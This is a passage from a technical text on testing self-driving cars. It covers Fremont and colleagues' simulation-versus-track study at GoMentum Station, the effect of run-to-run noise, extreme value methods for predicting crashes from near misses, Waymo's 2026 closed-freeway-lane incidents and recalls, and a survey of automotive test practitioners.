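Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested simulated cases on a real track. They built a detailed simulated copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test facility in Concord, California. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops partway and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the pause lasted. The score was the smallest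 distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian, and a run counted as unsafe if that distance was 2.5 m or less.

Fremont and colleagues drew 1,294 cases at random from the allowed ranges, and about 2 percent were unsafe. Because there were only three disturbances, they could plot the results and pick test cases by eye. They chose two unsafe cases, three "marginal" ones that passed but lay close to failing cases, and two safe ones surrounded by passing cases. A Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, then drove each case several times on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

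| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe A | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe B | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal A | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal B | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal C | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
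| Safe A | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe B | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of simulated-unsafe cases (62.5 percent) were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs of simulated-safe cases (93.3 percent) were safe. If the simulator's results were unrelated to the track results, and all 23 runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. But runs of the same case are similar, so it is fairer to compare cases than runs. The two simulated-unsafe cases had the highest failure rates of the seven, which would happen by chance one time in 21. The simulator therefore probably identified dangerous cases, but the sample is too small to say how reliably. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 62.5 percent figure runs from about 25 to 92 percent.

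The graded score predicted the track results less well than the pass/fail verdict did. Among the five cases that passed in simulation, those with smaller simulated distances did not tend to have smaller distances on the track. Marginal C had the second-largest simulated distance of all seven cases, yet it produced the only unsafe run among the simulated passes. Fremont and colleagues had labelled it marginal because cases with similar settings failed, which was a better warning than its own score. One unsafe run is weak evidence, but a tester choosing cases for a track could consider both a case's score and whether similar cases failed.

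The collision shows that TTC can understate danger. The lowest TTC in that run was 2.10 seconds, higher than in any of the other five unsafe runs and one of the safe runs. The car had braked and then repeatedly inched forward while the pedestrian hesitated. At such low speeds, dividing distance by speed gives a large number even when the car and pedestrian are almost touching. Fremont and colleagues also measured distance from the car's centre, so it could not reach zero even at contact. Even by distance, the collision was only the third-worst run, because a pedestrian beside a car can be closer to its centre than one in front of its bumper.

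These results support using a simulator to find failures more than to estimate how often they occur. Suppose 2 percent of cases are unsafe in simulation, and 62.5 percent of those fail on the track, while only 1 percent of the simulated-safe cases do. The track failure probability is then $0.02 \times 0.625 + 0.98 \times 0.01$, or about 2.2 percent. That is close to the simulator's figure, but 44 percent of the real failures come from cases the simulator passed. The track data can't rule out a failure rate well above 1 percent among simulated-safe cases. One failure in 15 runs of such cases is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.2 to 32 percent, and most of those runs were of marginal cases, so they don't represent the simulated passes as a whole.

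More track runs would narrow these ranges, but they take a lot of time and labor. About eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and calibrate the equipment, and about 25 runs took another half-day.

### Repeating the same test

The track runs also varied widely without anyone intending it. In five attempts at Marginal B, the smallest distance ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 m. Across all seven cases, repeated runs of the same case had a standard deviation of about 2.6 m, while the simulated scores spanned only about 4 m from the most to the least dangerous case. Noise that large can hide most differences between the cases.

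Some of the difference between the simulated and track results came from the test equipment. The platform could not start the dummy automatically, so a person watched a countdown and triggered it by hand. GPS errors also changed the car's starting position. To separate these effects from flaws in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated several of the track runs five more times each, using the actual timings and distances from the track.

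The researchers compared the car's paths using the *Skorokhod distance*, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths in position or timing, with one metre counting the same as one second. For the four track runs with accurate position records, the average distance between the real path and its simulations was between 5 and 11. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. The driving software also would not start from the real car's exact position, so the researchers had to move the simulated car slightly.

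The five simulations of each run should have been identical, but the average distance between their paths was 1.1 to 3.7. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from the way it exchanged data with the simulator. Fremont and colleagues measured how far the paths differed, but not how often a repeat changed the verdict from safe to unsafe.

A search that runs each disturbance only once can mistake this kind of variation for danger. Suppose 1,000 disturbances are equally dangerous, and repeated runs of each give scores with a standard deviation of 1 m. The lowest of the 1,000 scores will be about 3.2 m below the average, but running that disturbance again will usually give a score close to the average. A single run can also miss a real danger. A case that fails half the time, as Unsafe A did on the track, has a 50 percent chance of passing one run and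 about a 3 percent chance of passing five in a row.

Running promising cases several times reduces both errors but means fewer cases can be tested. Fremont and colleagues suggest also using the variation between runs. A failure that recurs in every simulation is more likely to recur on the track, while widely varying results may indicate that the driving system is too sensitive to small changes.

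Repeating a test helps less when the driving system makes inconsistent choices. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* documents such inconsistencies in eight open driving systems and concludes that testing cannot currently provide strong enough guarantees for them. It recommends designing the systems to behave consistently, so that one test result supports conclusions about related situations.

Repeating a test also shows whether its failures have the same cause. Fremont and colleagues replayed the car's internal data and attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning failures, in which Apollo switched between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The collision and one of the planning failures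 came from the same test case, so fixing one fault would not necessarily make that case safe.

### Predicting crashes from near misses

Public roads provide far more encounters than a track, but few crashes. Traffic researchers therefore try to predict the number of crashes from near misses, using *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. The method assumes that crashes lie at the far end of the same distribution as near misses.

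One version starts with every encounter in which the lowest TTC was below some limit $u$, such as 1.5 seconds. The shortfall is the amount by which TTC fell below that limit, so an encounter with a TTC of 1.2 seconds has a shortfall of 0.3 seconds. A crash is an encounter with a shortfall of $u$, where TTC reaches zero. For a high enough level of danger, theory suggests that the shortfalls approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*. If $N$ near misses occur in a year, the expected number of crashes is

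$$N\left(1 + \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the shortfalls and $\xi$ determines how quickly extreme ones die out. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $N e^{-u/\sigma}$. When $\xi$ is negative, shortfalls have a maximum of $-\sigma/\xi$, and if that maximum is no greater than $u$, the formula predicts no crashes at all.

Suppose cameras at a junction record 1,000 near misses in a year, with an average shortfall of 0.25 seconds. With $\xi = 0$, the prediction is $1{,}000 \times e^{-6}$, or about 2.5 crashes a year. With the same average shortfall, $\xi = 0.1$ gives 6 crashes, $\xi = -0.1$ gives 0.4, and $\xi = -0.2$ gives none. The prediction depends heavily on $\xi$, which describes the tail of the distribution, where there is the least data.

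If the true value of $\xi$ is zero, the standard error of its estimate is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.03 for 1,000 near misses. The 95 percent range for the prediction, which also allows for errors in the average shortfall, is roughly 1 to 6 crashes a year. Reaching the same precision by counting actual crashes would take a little over two years. With only 100 near misses, the uncertainty would be more than a factor of ten in either direction.

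These ranges also assume that the model is right. It can fail in several ways:

- **Crashes may have different causes from near misses.** Most near misses involve people who react in time. If the crashes come from drivers who never look up, the near misses contain little information about how often that happens.
- **The score may not reach its limit in a crash.** With a limit of 1.5 seconds, the collision on the GoMentum track would not even have counted as a near miss, because its lowest TTC was 2.10 seconds.
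- **The limit may be too high.** A higher limit provides more data, but it brings in ordinary encounters that may follow a different pattern.
- **Conditions may change.** Near misses from dry summer days may not predict crashes on icy mornings, and a software update can change how a self-driving car behaves everywhere at once.

A good fit to the near misses cannot rule out the first two problems. Testing the predictions requires crash records for the same kind of road users, from a period the researchers did not use for fitting.

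Multilevel splitting does not need to extrapolate, because the tester can keep running the system until some runs fail. An observer of public roads can't do this and has to extrapolate from the shape of the curve.

### Cars in closed freeway lanes

A score based on collisions can also miss a failure. On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The California Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because workers and equipment are present in such closures, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone events involved no injuries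 or collisions.

The restriction took effect on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

The problem was already known, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator in July, describes 13 earlier events. In April, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. Waymo attributed the defect to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. By 29 June it had installed new software on all the affected cars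 to improve how they recognised and prioritised construction zones.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The last three happened after another software update on 6 November that was meant to keep cars away from closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles and was still working on a remedy when *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) was published.

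None of these sources gives TTC values, but TTC could miss the failure. If the closed lane ahead is empty, TTC is infinite. If a car instead enters the lane at 30 m/s with a parked road roller 300 m ahead, and immediately brakes at 3 m/s², it stops halfway to the roller. Its TTC never falls below 10 seconds, so a search for low TTC would treat this run as harmless.

TTC could even guide the search in the wrong direction. If a car moves into a closed lane to avoid a slow vehicle ahead, its TTC rises as it makes the mistake, while a car that stays in the open lane and brakes gets a worse score. Waymo's description of cars prioritising other hazards suggests that something like this may have happened, though the filing does not describe individual manoeuvres.

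A tester can write the missing rule, that the car must stay out of closed lanes. In a simulator, where the tester has placed the cones, the car's distance from the closed lane can serve as a graded score that turns negative when the car enters. This score would detect every entry, but it might not help the search much before the first one. A car driving correctly in the next lane is always close to the cones, so its distance from them doesn't show whether the software has recognised the closure. The failure depends on a decision, as it did when the robot arm put the wrong carton in the basket. The search might do better by varying the conditions that affect the decision, such as cone spacing and the presence of another hazard.

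A risk function cannot reveal a failure in a situation that the tests leave out, so the tester also has to include closures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* restricts its tests to "nominal" conditions, which exclude temporary construction sites. That restriction is reasonable for studying whether a car handles ordinary traffic consistently.

The events also show how hard it is to confirm a fix on the road. Eight events in the 37 days to 6 November is about one every four or five days. If they had occurred independently at that rate, even an ineffective update would have been followed by three days without an event about half the time. By the rule of three, it would take about two weeks without an event to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen at all. In practice it would take longer, because the events are not independent. One closure can affect several cars, and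 the 13 events in the July filing happened on only three dates.

In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether a software update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo cars from illegally passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. A car can pass a stopped bus without coming close to hitting anyone, so here too the violation may not affect a collision score.

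Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is correct, the failures at lane closures can still be serious. A crash count includes only dangers that led to harm, and the closed lanes could have had workers in them.

### What test engineers use

Car makers already use some of the methods described here. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) compares the needs of one unnamed automotive company with published research, based on work with 21 practitioners there. Two of the four researchers work at Volvo Cars.

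Four practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing self-driving systems, and five practitioners rated them for importance. The two highest-rated questions were how engineers should change their testing for end-to-end systems, in which a neural network handles the whole driving task, and how to argue that the tests of such systems are complete. Song and colleagues then selected 17 relevant papers from 1,389 records and presented the main idea of each to all 21 practitioners in a workshop.

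One of the papers, by Ji and colleagues (2025), estimates failure probabilities for a black-box driving system by combining multilevel splitting with Markov chain Monte Carlo random walks. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques. They named scenario spaces with many dimensions as the main limitation. Even simple driving situations need many parameters, they said, and it was often unclear which ones the published studies had included.

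That complaint fits the experiments. Fremont and colleagues could find the dangerous region on a plot because they varied only three parameters, and Moss and colleagues mapped the runway detector's failures using only two. A real cut-in involves the positions and speeds of several vehicles over time, the weather, the road surface and errors in every sensor.

The practitioners found the scenarios from MORLOT, the reinforcement-learning tester that had originally seemed to outperform random search, hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic. They preferred methods that learned from real traffic or limited what other road users could do. They also valued tests at a car's physical limits, because differences between systems are clearest there. But many of their own scenarios were recordings of real drives that their tools could not freely alter, so a search could make only limited use of them,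 however good its risk function.

A review like this can show that engineers use a method and what difficulties they face, but not how well the method works, since Song and colleagues report no failure counts, costs or comparisons with random testing. They also don't report how many of the 21 practitioners held each opinion. The company may not be typical, though Song and colleagues argue that its work with other firms makes the findings likely to apply more widely.

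The importance ratings need similar caution because only five people gave them. The question of how to check that a simulator is credible, and how to deal with its differences from the real world, scored 4.20 out of 5, just behind the two leading questions at 4.40. If one person had rated it one point higher, it would have tied for first.
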